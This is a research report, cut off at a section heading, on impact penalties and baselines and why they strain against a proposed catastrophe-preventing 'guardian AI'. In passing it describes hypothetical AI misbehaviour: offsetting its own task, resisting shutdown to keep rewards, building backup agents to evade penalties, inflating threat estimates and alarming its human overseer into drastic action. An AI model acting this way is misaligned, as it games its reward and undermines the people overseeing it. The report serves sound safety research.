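# Impact penalties for a guardian AI that must sometimes act on a large scale

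## What an impact penalty is, and why a guardian AI strains it

An impact penalty reduces an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world. Researchers in AI safety proposed it as a safeguard against badly specified goals. If every large change lowers its reward, a system with the wrong goal should at least do limited damage. A guardian AI, so far only a proposal, is a powerful AI whose sole mandate is to prevent catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or the release of a hostile AI. Both ideas are meant to get something useful from a powerful system without first giving it a complete account of human values. A cautious designer might want to combine them, but the penalty would also apply to stopping a catastrophe, which changes the world a great deal.

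### Why penalize change in general

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its designers reward it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. They can add a penalty for knocking over the vase once they think of it. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm for a system that acts in the open world. The reward gives no weight to anything missing from the list, so the system may wreck it for even a tiny gain on the task.

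One remedy they discuss is to penalize any change to the environment. The robot could still act, but it would prefer ways of moving the box that disturb little else. A variant limits its total impact. The penalty targets side effects, which are changes the AI causes that are neither the purpose of its task nor an accepted consequence of it. Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons for addressing side effects in general. Side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one penalty could work for many systems. They are also probably harmful on average, because the present state of things may already reflect what people want, and a random disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. This second argument is weakest in the situations where a guardian AI would work.

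The promise of the approach is clearest in a test that Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Making the strawberries takes technology far beyond anything humans have, so the AI must be powerful. Safety depends entirely on the "do nothing else" condition, and the hope is that this is easier to specify than the whole range of human values.

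Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put the penalty into a general form. At each time step the AI receives

total reward = r − λ × d(s, b)

Here r is the reward for the task and s is the actual state of the world. The baseline b is the state or course of events against which the designers measure the AI's impact. One natural choice is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between s and b as a number. The penalty strength λ, which Krakovna and colleagues write as β, sets the weight of a unit of impact relative to the task reward.

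This discourages impact without forbidding it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an omelette. A hard rule that the AI must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid making one, because nobody can unbreak an egg. Under a penalty, the AI breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it walks around a vase in its path because breaking it would save only a second or two. The two cases differ only in the size of the task reward. The formula doesn't classify broken eggs as acceptable, and it would allow a much larger harm if the task's reward were large enough.

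### Three ways to measure deviation

Deviation is hard to measure because every act moves an enormous number of atoms, so a raw count of physical change gives absurd answers. Naiff and Goel relay a thought experiment in which an AI finds that its actions have put the Earth slightly off balance and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The measure also depends on how designers represent the world. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. One proposed response is to choose features at a sensible level of detail, perhaps billions of them, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize departures from the values they would have had anyway.

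Other researchers looked instead at what the AI could still bring about from the state it has reached. Three measures do this, and an example with two vases on a shelf shows how they differ. The AI can break either vase but can't mend them. The shelf therefore has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. In the baseline, both are whole.

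Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

UR(s, b) = 1 − R(s, b)

R(s, b) is the reachability of b from s. Krakovna and colleagues define it as the expected value of γᴺ when the AI follows the best possible policy, where N is the number of steps from s to b and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching b that the AI can achieve. In the shelf example, an AI that has broken one vase can never return to the baseline, so UR is 1. UR is still 1 if it breaks both, so breaking the second vase adds no penalty.

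Krakovna and colleagues show the same flaw in a small simulated world called Box, where an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the side. The agent can push it back from there, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither path allows a return to the exact starting state. Both pushes therefore receive the maximum penalty, which gives the agent no reason to take the longer path. The penalty failed with every baseline they tried.

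Relative reachability is a deviation measure that counts how many states have become harder to reach than from the baseline:

RR(s, b) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0), summed over all n states x

From the shelf with both vases whole, the AI can reach all four states. With the left vase broken, it can reach only two, so RR is 2/4, or 0.5. With both broken, it can reach only its current state, so RR is 3/4, or 0.75. The penalty now increases with the amount of breakage, and in Box it is larger for the corner than for the side. The "max" in the formula ignores gains, so an action gets no penalty for making new states reachable.

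The attainable utility measure replaces states with goals:

AU(s, b) = (1/m) × Σ |V(b, g) − V(s, g)|, summed over m goals g

V(s, g) is the most reward the AI could collect for goal g if it started from s and pursued nothing else. The goals can be arbitrary, and nobody has to hold them. For the shelf, two goals could be a whole left vase and a whole right vase, each worth 1 while it is still possible and 0 afterwards. Breaking one vase gives AU = 0.5, and breaking both gives AU = 1.

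The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses, an important difference from relative reachability. Suppose a locked cabinet stands next to the shelf, having it open is a third goal, and the AI finds the key. The attainable value of that goal rises from 0 to 1, so AU is 1/3 although the AI has broken nothing. Relative reachability would not penalize finding the key. Turner and colleagues built attainable utility preservation (AUP) on this idea. It penalizes changes, in either direction, in how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals. Naiff and Goel count it as a bonus that such an AI has a reason not to amass power, but this is less clearly a bonus for a guardian, which needs some power to be useful.

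Impact penalties have some experimental support, but not much. Krakovna and colleagues tested them on a learning agent in simple simulated grid worlds. Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all the bad incentives tested when combined with one particular baseline. They call this a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent, and don't claim to have solved the problem of side effects.

### Proposals for a guardian

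*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) gives one detailed early sketch of a guardian. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a massive force of robots. Its programmed goals include a strong inhibition against changing those goals, and mandates to prevent any technology that would threaten its work and to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It should also help to abolish disease and scarcity, which goes well beyond guarding. The nanny is meant to give humanity time to work out how to go through the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, before it happens by accident. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity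 permanently.

He argues first that nobody can halt technological progress, and that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage with ever less skill. He expects human institutions to fall further behind in watching for such damage. He thinks a nanny is a very hard engineering project, but easier than building an AI that can improve itself without limit and reliably stay benevolent. He adds that a permanent brake on technology would be undesirable, so he limits the nanny's term to 200 years. He more or less accepts the complaint that this needs a world government, saying that either one party installs the nanny without asking or the great powers cooperate more than they do today. He admits there is no perfect solution to the danger that the nanny misreads its goals. He relies on a further goal, that it stay open to the suggestion that it has misread the others, and concedes that it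 might misread that one too.

According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of a fully benevolent AI. If so, a nanny AI would be little easier to build. An impact penalty seems a natural reply, because it would limit the damage from a misread goal without requiring anyone to get the goals exactly right. Goertzel's sketch of a nanny AI does not include an impact penalty. Its nearest equivalent is an inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance. This limits how unpopular the nanny's actions may be, but does not limit their size.

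Yudkowsky's version of the guardian performs a single task. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage, would qualify, but curing cancer would not. For anyone who wants to build a limited AI, the entry treats the central question as which pivotal act to choose, so that an AI that does this act and not some other things is much safer to build. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe. A companion entry, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, lists low impact as one of the subproblems of making such an AI safe, so the demands for a decisive act and for low impact come from the same research programme.

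Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that the act has to be big, because a safe but weak AI would not stop another developer from building a dangerous one some months later. His example of a sufficient act is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power that the real task would take, not as a proposal. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", because an AI weak enough to be harmless for that reason alone is also too weak to stop the other developers. He compares an AI in the middle of a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only as long as its design actively keeps it from melting down.

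Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to the plan of one decisive act by one actor. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues that the plan does harm long before anyone acts. A laboratory that means to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who are comfortable with that. Other laboratories hear of it as staff change jobs, fear for their property and physical safety, and race harder. If the laboratory does get a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, and may do something rash. Critch adds that even if the world has to stop unsafe projects, it does not follow that the first group with a powerful AI has to do it. That group could demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders and win their help with regulation.

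A follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), describes the alternative. Critch pictures an internet with far better security and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on everyone, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each built and installed parts of it, he would call it a pivotal process. He thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece and alarms fewer people.

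In a comment on the first post, someone addressed in the thread as John argued that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them to the odds that acting together would succeed. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous. Governments have not banned it, although the risk is easy to understand and no great industry depends on it. He estimated that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for the hostility it provokes. In a comment on the second post, Yudkowsky replied that the process only sounds gentler because Critch leaves it vague. He asked who runs the pulse devices and what happens to a country that refuses to have its computers monitored.

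I do not think the exchange is settled, and I would not put much weight on the orders of magnitude, since John gives no calculation for them.

Critch says he does not claim that humanity will manage the distributed version. But the two sides agree on more than they dispute, because Critch keeps the pivotal change and divides it among many actors, so the total change is no smaller. An exchange under his first post implies that the change must be larger still. One commenter asked what would stop governments from rebuilding the chip factories, and the answer was that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also kept new ones from being built.

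### The conflict

Three premises are enough to set the guardian against the penalty.

1. To do its job, a guardian must sometimes cause a large change.
2. An impact penalty lowers the reward for causing a large change.
3. The penalty depends on the size of a change and contains nothing about whether the change is good.

A penalty strong enough to stop a guardian AI from making a catastrophic mistake will therefore also discourage a rescue on the same scale.

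Premise 1 is open to challenge, since a phone call might be enough to prevent some catastrophes. But a deviation measure applies to the resulting state of the world, and a phone call that prevents a pandemic has a huge effect on that state even though the action is small. Whether that effect should count depends on which effects of the task should be exempt. Premise 2 holds by construction, though how much it matters depends on λ and the baseline.

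Premise 3 is the one designers accepted on purpose. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for what people care about, which is avoiding harm to others; if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. The stand-in is reasonable for a robot in a tidy office, where most unplanned changes are for the worse. It is much less reasonable when the world is about to get far worse on its own, which is when people would want a guardian. Designers could weight each change by how good or bad it is, but they would then need the account of human values that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

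### The laboratory example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the conflict. A laboratory may release a pathogen, and stopping the release is worth a task reward of 100. For simplicity, the percentages below assume that the release would go ahead if the guardian did nothing. The guardian can warn the authorities, which stops the release 30% of the time and has an impact of 1. It can freeze that laboratory, for example by locking its doors and equipment, which works 90% of the time and has an impact of 10. Or it can close every such laboratory in the world, which works 99% of the time and has an impact of 100. Averting the outbreak is itself a change of size 200, measured against a world in which the outbreak happens.

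The table gives the expected score of each option, first without a penalty and then with λ = 1. The last column adds the averted outbreak, multiplied by the chance of averting it, to the impact.

| Option (invented numbers) | No penalty | λ = 1, action only | λ = 1, averted outbreak included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn the authorities | 30 | 29 | −31 |
| Freeze that laboratory | 90 | 80 | −100 |
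| Close every such laboratory | 99 | −1 | −199 |

Without a penalty, the guardian closes every such laboratory for a gain of nine percentage points. With a penalty on the action alone, it freezes the one dangerous laboratory and leaves the rest open, which is the restraint an impact penalty is meant to provide. If the averted outbreak also counts as impact, each outbreak averted earns 100 but incurs a penalty of 200, so doing nothing scores best and the other options rank in reverse order of how well they protect people.

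The figure of 200 is based on a deviation measure that counts changes in both directions, as attainable utility does. Relative reachability counts only lost options, and a world without the outbreak has probably lost few of them, so its penalty would be closer to the figure in the middle column. It would still penalize the guardian for every laboratory it closed, dangerous or not.

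## What should a guardian's impact be measured against?

If the penalty counts the averted outbreak as impact, the guardian in the laboratory example does best by doing nothing. Whether the penalty counts it depends first on the baseline, and researchers have mostly worked with three. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the AI began its work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing since it began. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had acted as it did until its most recent step and done nothing on that step.

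In a room where only the AI moves anything, the starting state and the inaction baseline are identical. The choice between them matters much more for a guardian, which designers would build for worlds where someone else is about to change a great deal.

### The starting state, and interference

Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated world called Sushi to test the starting-state baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each move the agent makes, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. If it walks through the square with the sushi, it knocks the dish off the belt, but it can reach the goal in the same number of steps by going around. Its task doesn't include saving the sushi, so it should leave the dish alone.

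They trained a simple learning agent over 10,000 episodes and scored its behaviour from 0 (it takes the sushi away) to 1 (it goes straight to the goal). Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, it scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, because an eaten dish counts as a departure from the start and the agent can prevent it. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1 under every penalty. The unreachability penalty did no harm with the starting-state baseline, but only because nothing can rewind the belt. The agent can never return to the starting state, so the penalty is constant. Krakovna, interviewed by Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, called this an artifact of the toy world.

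This behaviour is interference, which means stopping a process the AI did not cause, only because the penalty rewards keeping things as they were. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) define it formally in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An incentive to interfere exists if some course of action scores higher than the baseline policy, for instance doing nothing, when the task reward is removed and only the penalty (or an equivalent bonus) is left. They tested a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, in a version of Sushi where the agent had to take a detour to reach the dish. Without a baseline, the agent took the detour and removed the food in every episode. It never did so when the bonus covered only tasks that would also have been achievable if it had done nothing. A neural network that approximated the bonus was less reliable, but the baseline still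 cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

Interference can seem desirable in a guardian. In the laboratory example, the starting state contains no outbreak, so the penalty includes the outbreak itself, a change of 200, whenever it happens. At λ = 1, doing nothing scores −200, warning the authorities −111, closing every laboratory −3 and freezing the one laboratory 60, so the guardian freezes that laboratory, as people would want.

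But suppose the same laboratory is about to release a vaccine, which would also change the world by 200. The guardian earns nothing for stopping it. Letting the release go ahead scores −200, while freezing the laboratory scores −30, with 10 for the freeze itself and 20 for the one-in-ten chance that it fails. The guardian therefore blocks the vaccine for the same reason it blocked the pathogen. Naiff and Goel drop this baseline because it would cause so much stagnation.

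### Doing nothing, and offsetting

The inaction baseline removes the problem in Sushi. The person eats the dish both in the real world and in the imagined world where the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. But the baseline creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated in a world called Vase.

Here the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The agent is a guardian on a very small scale, since its only job is to prevent a loss. It should lift the vase off and then stay put for the rest of the 20 steps. An agent with no penalty did this almost perfectly, scoring 0.98. Under the inaction baseline, five of the eight penalties tested made the agent lift the vase off, collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. A sixth penalty sometimes did the same.

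This is offsetting, undoing the results of one's own task to return to the baseline. The vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation, and the penalty recurs at every step until the vase is broken. The deviation can be tiny, such as the few extra steps the agent needs to reach a state with a broken vase from one where it is intact, which a measure that discounts distant states counts as a loss. The agent loses no reward by moving in Vase, so any penalty above zero is reason enough to put the vase back.

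Two penalties avoided the problem because they ignored how long it takes to reach a state and did not count gains in options. An agent that has saved the vase can still break it later, so by these measures it has lost no option and has nothing to undo. This is an uncomfortable basis for a guardian's good behaviour, because the penalty for averting the outbreak would stay at zero only as long as the guardian could still cause it. Destroying the last sample of the pathogen would count as an impact.

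Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace offsetting to a gap in the task reward. Designers usually reward an event that signals success, such as lifting the vase off the belt, but the reason for the task is a consequence of that event, an unbroken vase. Designers can't list every consequence, and those they leave out earn no reward. The penalty still applies to the omitted consequences because they differ from the baseline, even though they are what made the task worth doing.

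Krakovna has come to a similar view. On AXRP she attributed the failure in Vase to the reward function, which should reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact. (In her first version of Vase, the agent kept taking the vase off the belt and putting it back to collect the reward again.) Filan asked how this would work for a cure for cancer, whose value lies in everything people do with their longer lives. She agreed that it is difficult to specify all the good effects that follow from a task, and said she had no good answer.

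The repair creates further problems for a guardian. Lindner and colleagues note that many tasks have no end state to reward, that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore harm, and that an AI that keeps receiving rewards after its task is done has a reason to resist shutdown. All three problems apply to preventing catastrophes, because the work never ends, the rewards are large, and a guardian rewarded for each day without an outbreak would lose future rewards if anyone switched it off.

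In the laboratory example, the guardian may not intervene at all, in which case it has nothing to offset. The outbreak happens in the world where the guardian does nothing, so a measure that counts changes in both directions penalizes it for preventing the outbreak, and at λ = 1 it does not act. If the designers lower λ until it does, offsetting becomes a risk, because once the guardian has collected its reward for the freeze, it has a reason to unlock the doors and let the release go ahead.

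### One step at a time

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, stops the guardian from undoing its work. Once the agent in Vase has lifted the vase off the belt, the next comparison starts from a world in which doing nothing leaves the vase safe. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it earns the reward for it. All eight penalties performed well in Vase with this baseline.

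The stepwise inaction baseline needs an addition to handle delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing can no longer prevent the breakage, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the agent is never penalized for it. Designers therefore use predictions called inaction rollouts. At each step, they compare the predicted future if the agent acts with the predicted future if it does nothing, assuming in both cases that it does nothing afterwards.

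The addition brings back the guardian's original difficulty. An outbreak takes time to develop, so the worlds with and without the freeze look much alike a moment after it, and comparing only the present would penalize little more than the locked doors. A rollout follows both worlds into the future, where only one has an outbreak, and this difference adds the 200 to the penalty. The guardian in the example again stands by. Designers could shorten the rollout so that it ends before the outbreak, but it would then also miss a slow disaster that the guardian itself had started.

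The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for offsetting that people want. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this in the 2020 paper with an agent that has to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open on its way out, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized at that step, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, the baseline includes the open door and the broken vase. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, so the agent leaves without closing it. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, reversing the 2018 paper's preference for the stepwise one.

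A guardian would often take measures that people would want lifted once the danger was over. To stop a release, it might lock a building, take over a control system or halt flights from a city. Under the stepwise baseline, a locked building becomes part of the baseline one step after the guardian locks it, and an impact measure that counts changes in both directions would penalize unlocking it. This baseline protects the rescue but also makes emergency measures permanent. The baseline that encourages the guardian to lift them also encourages it to undo the rescue.

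According to Lindner and colleagues, a better baseline would have to lead an AI to undo things it did only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but keep the consequences of completing the task, such as an unbroken vase. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

Two partial remedies instead change when the baseline is set. Naiff and Goel consider an AI that chooses a plan for a limited period and compares the whole plan with doing nothing from the start of that period. Such an AI would close the door it had just opened, but would have no reason to reverse what it did years ago, which other people's decisions may now depend on. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline when the AI completes its task, though she called the idea "a bit hacky". Either remedy could work if the guardian lifted its emergency measures after the threat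 had passed and before the baseline moved. If the baseline moved while the laboratory was still frozen, it would include both the freeze and the resulting safety.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines treat doing nothing as harmless, which is reasonable for a cleaning robot. Krakovna and colleagues give a driverless car on a winding road as a counterexample. If the car's AI does nothing at any moment, the car crashes and the coffee in the cup holder spills, so the AI is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself. Lindner and colleagues point out that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same flaw if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. They argue that the baseline should be a safe policy, and that designers must find one before they can use impact penalties for any task that needs continuous control.

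Guarding is such a task whenever the guardian is holding back a threat. If the baseline is a catastrophe, the guardian can destroy, without penalty, anything the catastrophe would have destroyed. Suppose the outbreak in the laboratory example would force every laboratory in the world to close. Under a measure that counts only losses, closing them all to prevent the outbreak then has an impact of zero instead of 100, because they would also be closed in the baseline. Closing them scores 99, so the guardian chooses it over the freeze, which scores at most 90. Whether this baseline makes a guardian too timid or reckless can therefore depend on the deviation measure.

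*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses a similar problem by judging an AI against two reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the AI, and any performance below it is harmful. The "orthogonal value" is the worth of a course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly what would be left if the benefits of human effort disappeared. Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. In the paper's worked example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already created, and 3.7 from the improvements they go on to make.

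Their definition works only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, which they expect in realistic cases. But a guardian has to act when the world would otherwise be heading for ruin. The baseline value then drops towards the orthogonal value, which shrinks the distance between them that serves as their unit of catastrophe. A guardian could destroy most of what people have built and still end up close to its baseline.

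Designers would also have to decide what doing nothing means. In a simulated grid, it is one of the available moves. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed the comparison with inaction in 2017, defined it as a world in which nobody ever turns the AI on. That differs from a world where a guardian exists but sits idle, because its presence alone may deter attackers. The deterrence counts as an impact only if the guardian is measured against a world without it. If people have also dismantled their own alarms because they rely on the guardian, they would be worse off if it suddenly stopped acting than if they had never built it.

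A more general difficulty is that the world is sensitive to small disturbances. Any act eventually changes the weather, so the future after an act differs greatly from the future after inaction. Lindner and colleagues expect this to push an AI towards doing nothing, especially if it predicts well, because it then foresees more of the differences. If designers lower λ enough for the AI to act, the penalty may become too weak to deter real harm. The researchers are less concerned about actions that an AI rarely needs, such as firing onboard weapons, because blocking these barely affects its normal work, but a guardian's normal work may consist of rare, forceful actions.

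### The backup problem

Armstrong noticed another way for an inaction baseline to fail. Suppose two AIs have the same task, and each will take over if the other doesn't perform it. If either did nothing, the other would do almost exactly what the first had been about to do. Each therefore counts its own impact as close to zero, although together they may change the world enormously. An AI could even build such a partner. Building it might incur only a small penalty, and afterwards neither AI would be penalized much.

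Suppose that, in the laboratory example, a second guardian will close every laboratory if the first does nothing. The first guardian's baseline is then a world with every laboratory closed, so closing them itself has no impact and scores 99. If it instead freezes the one dangerous laboratory and the second guardian stands down, the world differs from the baseline by about 90, the gap between an impact of 100 and one of 10. At λ = 1, the freeze scores 90 − 90 = 0. The penalty now favors closing every laboratory over freezing one, and the second guardian can reason the same way about the first. Designers could treat all guardians as one agent and use the world in which none of them acts as the baseline, but that baseline is the outbreak again.

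If the second guardian in the example had been ready to freeze only the one laboratory, the first could have done the same without penalty, but would still have incurred a penalty for anything more drastic. A designer could therefore measure the real guardian's impact against what a hypothetical partner like this would do, without building the partner.

### A baseline that includes a response

In this report, a threat-response baseline is one that assumes a specified, adequate response to the threat instead of no response. None of the works named here formally defines one. Lindner and colleagues come closest, suggesting that experts could design a policy known to be safe and use it as the baseline, but they warn that this can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

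In its simplest form, the guardian pays only for impact beyond that of the specified response:

total reward = r − λ × max(I(a) − I(a\*), 0)

I(a) is the impact of the action the guardian takes, and I(a\*) is the impact of the specified response. In the laboratory example, suppose the specified response is to freeze the one laboratory, which has an impact of 10. Most of the averted outbreak is already in the baseline, so the calculation leaves it out. Warning and freezing then incur no penalty and score 30 and 90, so freezing scores higher at any λ. Closing every laboratory has an excess impact of 90 and scores 99 − 90λ. This is lower than the score for freezing only if λ is greater than 0.1, so designers still have to set the penalty strength with some care.

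The penalty could also apply when the guardian falls short of the response. It would then cover every difference from the baseline in either direction, including any difference in the chance of an outbreak. The table compares the results at λ = 1.

| Option (invented numbers, λ = 1) | Starting state | Inaction | Threat response, excess only | Threat response, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
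| Do nothing | −200 | 0 | 0 | −190 |
| Warn the authorities | −111 | −31 | 30 | −99 |
| Freeze that laboratory | 60 | −100 | 90 | 90 |
| Close every such laboratory | −3 | −199 | 9 | −9 |

Penalizing the guardian for having either more or less impact than the baseline gives the same ranking as using the starting state as the baseline, and for a similar reason: the penalty itself pushes the guardian to act. Without the task reward, the guardian would still freeze the laboratory, because that is where its penalty is zero. This doesn't count as interference under the formal definition, because the baseline policy scores best, but that is only because the designers have made intervention the baseline. If the penalty applies only to impact above the baseline, doing nothing and freezing the laboratory both score zero without the task reward. The guardian is then allowed to respond, but the penalty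 doesn't push it to, which seems safer.

How well this works depends on where the specified response comes from. It could be what human institutions would do if they knew what the guardian knows. The condition is needed because the inaction baseline already includes anything they would do without the guardian's help, and if they don't know about the threat, that baseline is still an outbreak. In the example, the specified response is then the warning, with an impact of 1, so freezing has an excess of 9 and beats warning as long as λ is below about 6.7. This version stays closest to ordinary practice, but it also carries over the institutions' weaknesses. If they come to rely on the guardian and lose their ability to respond, the baseline becomes a weaker response too.

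The second possibility is the least forceful response that meets some standard of success. The guardian then doesn't have to copy slow institutions, and the baseline adjusts to threats of different sizes. However, the baseline also depends on where the standard is set. If the response must stop the release at least 80% of the time, freezing the one laboratory is enough. If it must do so 95% of the time, only closing every laboratory qualifies. That becomes the baseline, so no option is penalized, and the guardian closes them all for the extra nine percentage points. If the guardian also estimates the success rates, it could get the same result by rating the freeze too low.

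A protocol written in advance takes that judgement away from the guardian, and people could debate and test it before any emergency. But its writers can't foresee every threat, just as the writers of a list of forbidden harms can't foresee every vase. The formula reduces this problem somewhat, because a guardian that goes beyond the protocol is penalized for the excess impact instead of breaking a rule. Suppose the protocol provides for freezing one laboratory and the pathogen turns out to be in three. Freezing all three has an impact of 30 and an excess of 20. If it works 90% of the time, it still scores better than a warning as long as λ is below 3. For a kind of threat that the protocol doesn't mention, the designers need a default, and if that default is inaction, the guardian will again stand by.

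### False alarms and the meaning of "adequate"

The discussion so far has assumed that the threat is real. Now let p be the probability that it is, so that the expected task rewards become 30p for warning, 90p for freezing and 99p for closing every laboratory. Suppose first that designers keep the inaction baseline and exempt the averted outbreak from the penalty. At λ = 1, the guardian then behaves roughly as a sensible official would. It does nothing if p is below about 3%, warns the authorities if p is between 3% and 15%, and freezes the laboratory if p is higher.

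Under the threat-response baseline with freezing as the specified response, the guardian incurs no penalty for freezing a laboratory whenever it regards the situation as a threat. At p = 1%, freezing earns an expected 0.9, more than a warning or doing nothing, so the guardian would freeze 99 harmless laboratories for every dangerous one. The baseline therefore needs a trigger, such as a minimum probability that someone other than the guardian confirms, or an exemption that grows with the threat (which would give the guardian a reason to inflate its estimates). This is a major drawback, even though the baseline ensures that setting λ too high doesn't prevent the freeze.

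Uncertainty is a problem for the older baselines too. The 2020 proof that a baseline removes interference covers only worlds without chance. On AXRP, Krakovna described a person who has a 10% chance of coming in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi if the person was going to come, but destroying it is a side effect if they weren't. She said that the comparison has to be with what would actually have happened, not with an average over what might have happened, and that she had no satisfactory way to do this outside a simulation. A guardian never learns which case it was in, because a successful freeze and a needless one look the same afterwards.

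A more basic objection is that a threat-response baseline isn't a baseline. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline policy to show what would happen by default, whether or not that is safe or achieves anything. The default outcome may be terrible, but the AI didn't cause it, and the baseline exists to filter out whatever the AI didn't cause. The baseline also stays the same for every task. A specified response to a pathogen is an effective strategy for one task, so designers would have to choose another response for a cyberattack, and each time they would have to judge how much force the threat justifies.

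This conflicts with the view of Lindner and colleagues that a baseline should be safe. For most robots both views lead to the same baseline, since doing nothing is both the default and safe. For a guardian, the default can be a catastrophe. A safe baseline then seems the better fit, because a measure of how far the guardian has departed from a catastrophe gives people little information they can use. Choosing a safe baseline does mean giving up on a penalty free of value judgements. Krakovna has largely given up on that herself, saying on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

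Whoever defines "adequate" therefore decides how much the guardian may do without penalty. A government that wrote the protocol could define closing a rival country's laboratories as the adequate response, and the penalty would treat the closure as no impact. Marklund and colleagues make a related point about a 2024 definition of reward hacking (pursuing a flawed reward at the expense of what people want), which lets the theorist choose the comparison policy. Doing worse than that policy isn't necessarily harmful, since the policy may be very good. Similarly, a guardian that stays within a generous threat-response baseline may still do harm.

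### Always deferring to a human

One proposal would leave the choice of reference to the people in charge. Marklund and colleagues report that the AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy, in a 2021 blog post, considered an AI that can hand each decision over to a human. Her reference point is the expected performance of an AI that hands over every decision, so nobody has to define an adequate response in advance.

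In the laboratory example, this reference is a threat-response baseline, with freezing as the response, if the human would order the freeze. It is the inaction baseline if the human would ask for more evidence while the release went ahead. The reference also depends on how well informed the human is, and the guardian may control much of that information. A guardian could gain more freedom by alarming the human into choosing drastic measures, which would raise its own reference point.

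Kosoy's proposal also measures how well the AI performs rather than how much it changes. It requires the AI to do at least as well as the human would have done. This rules out a guardian that stands by when a human would have acted, but it still allows the guardian to close every laboratory. If the human would only have warned the authorities, closing every laboratory scores 99 on the task reward, compared with 30 for the warning. Designers could judge performance by everything people care about, including the loss of the laboratories, but then they would need the full account of human values that the penalty was supposed to replace.

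## Telling the protection a guardian provides from its side effects

A threat-response baseline works only for a response that someone has specified. Designers could instead keep the simpler inaction baseline and exempt the effects people want, such as preventing the outbreak in the laboratory example. They would then need a rule to separate those effects from everything else the guardian changed.

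### Which consequences belong to the task

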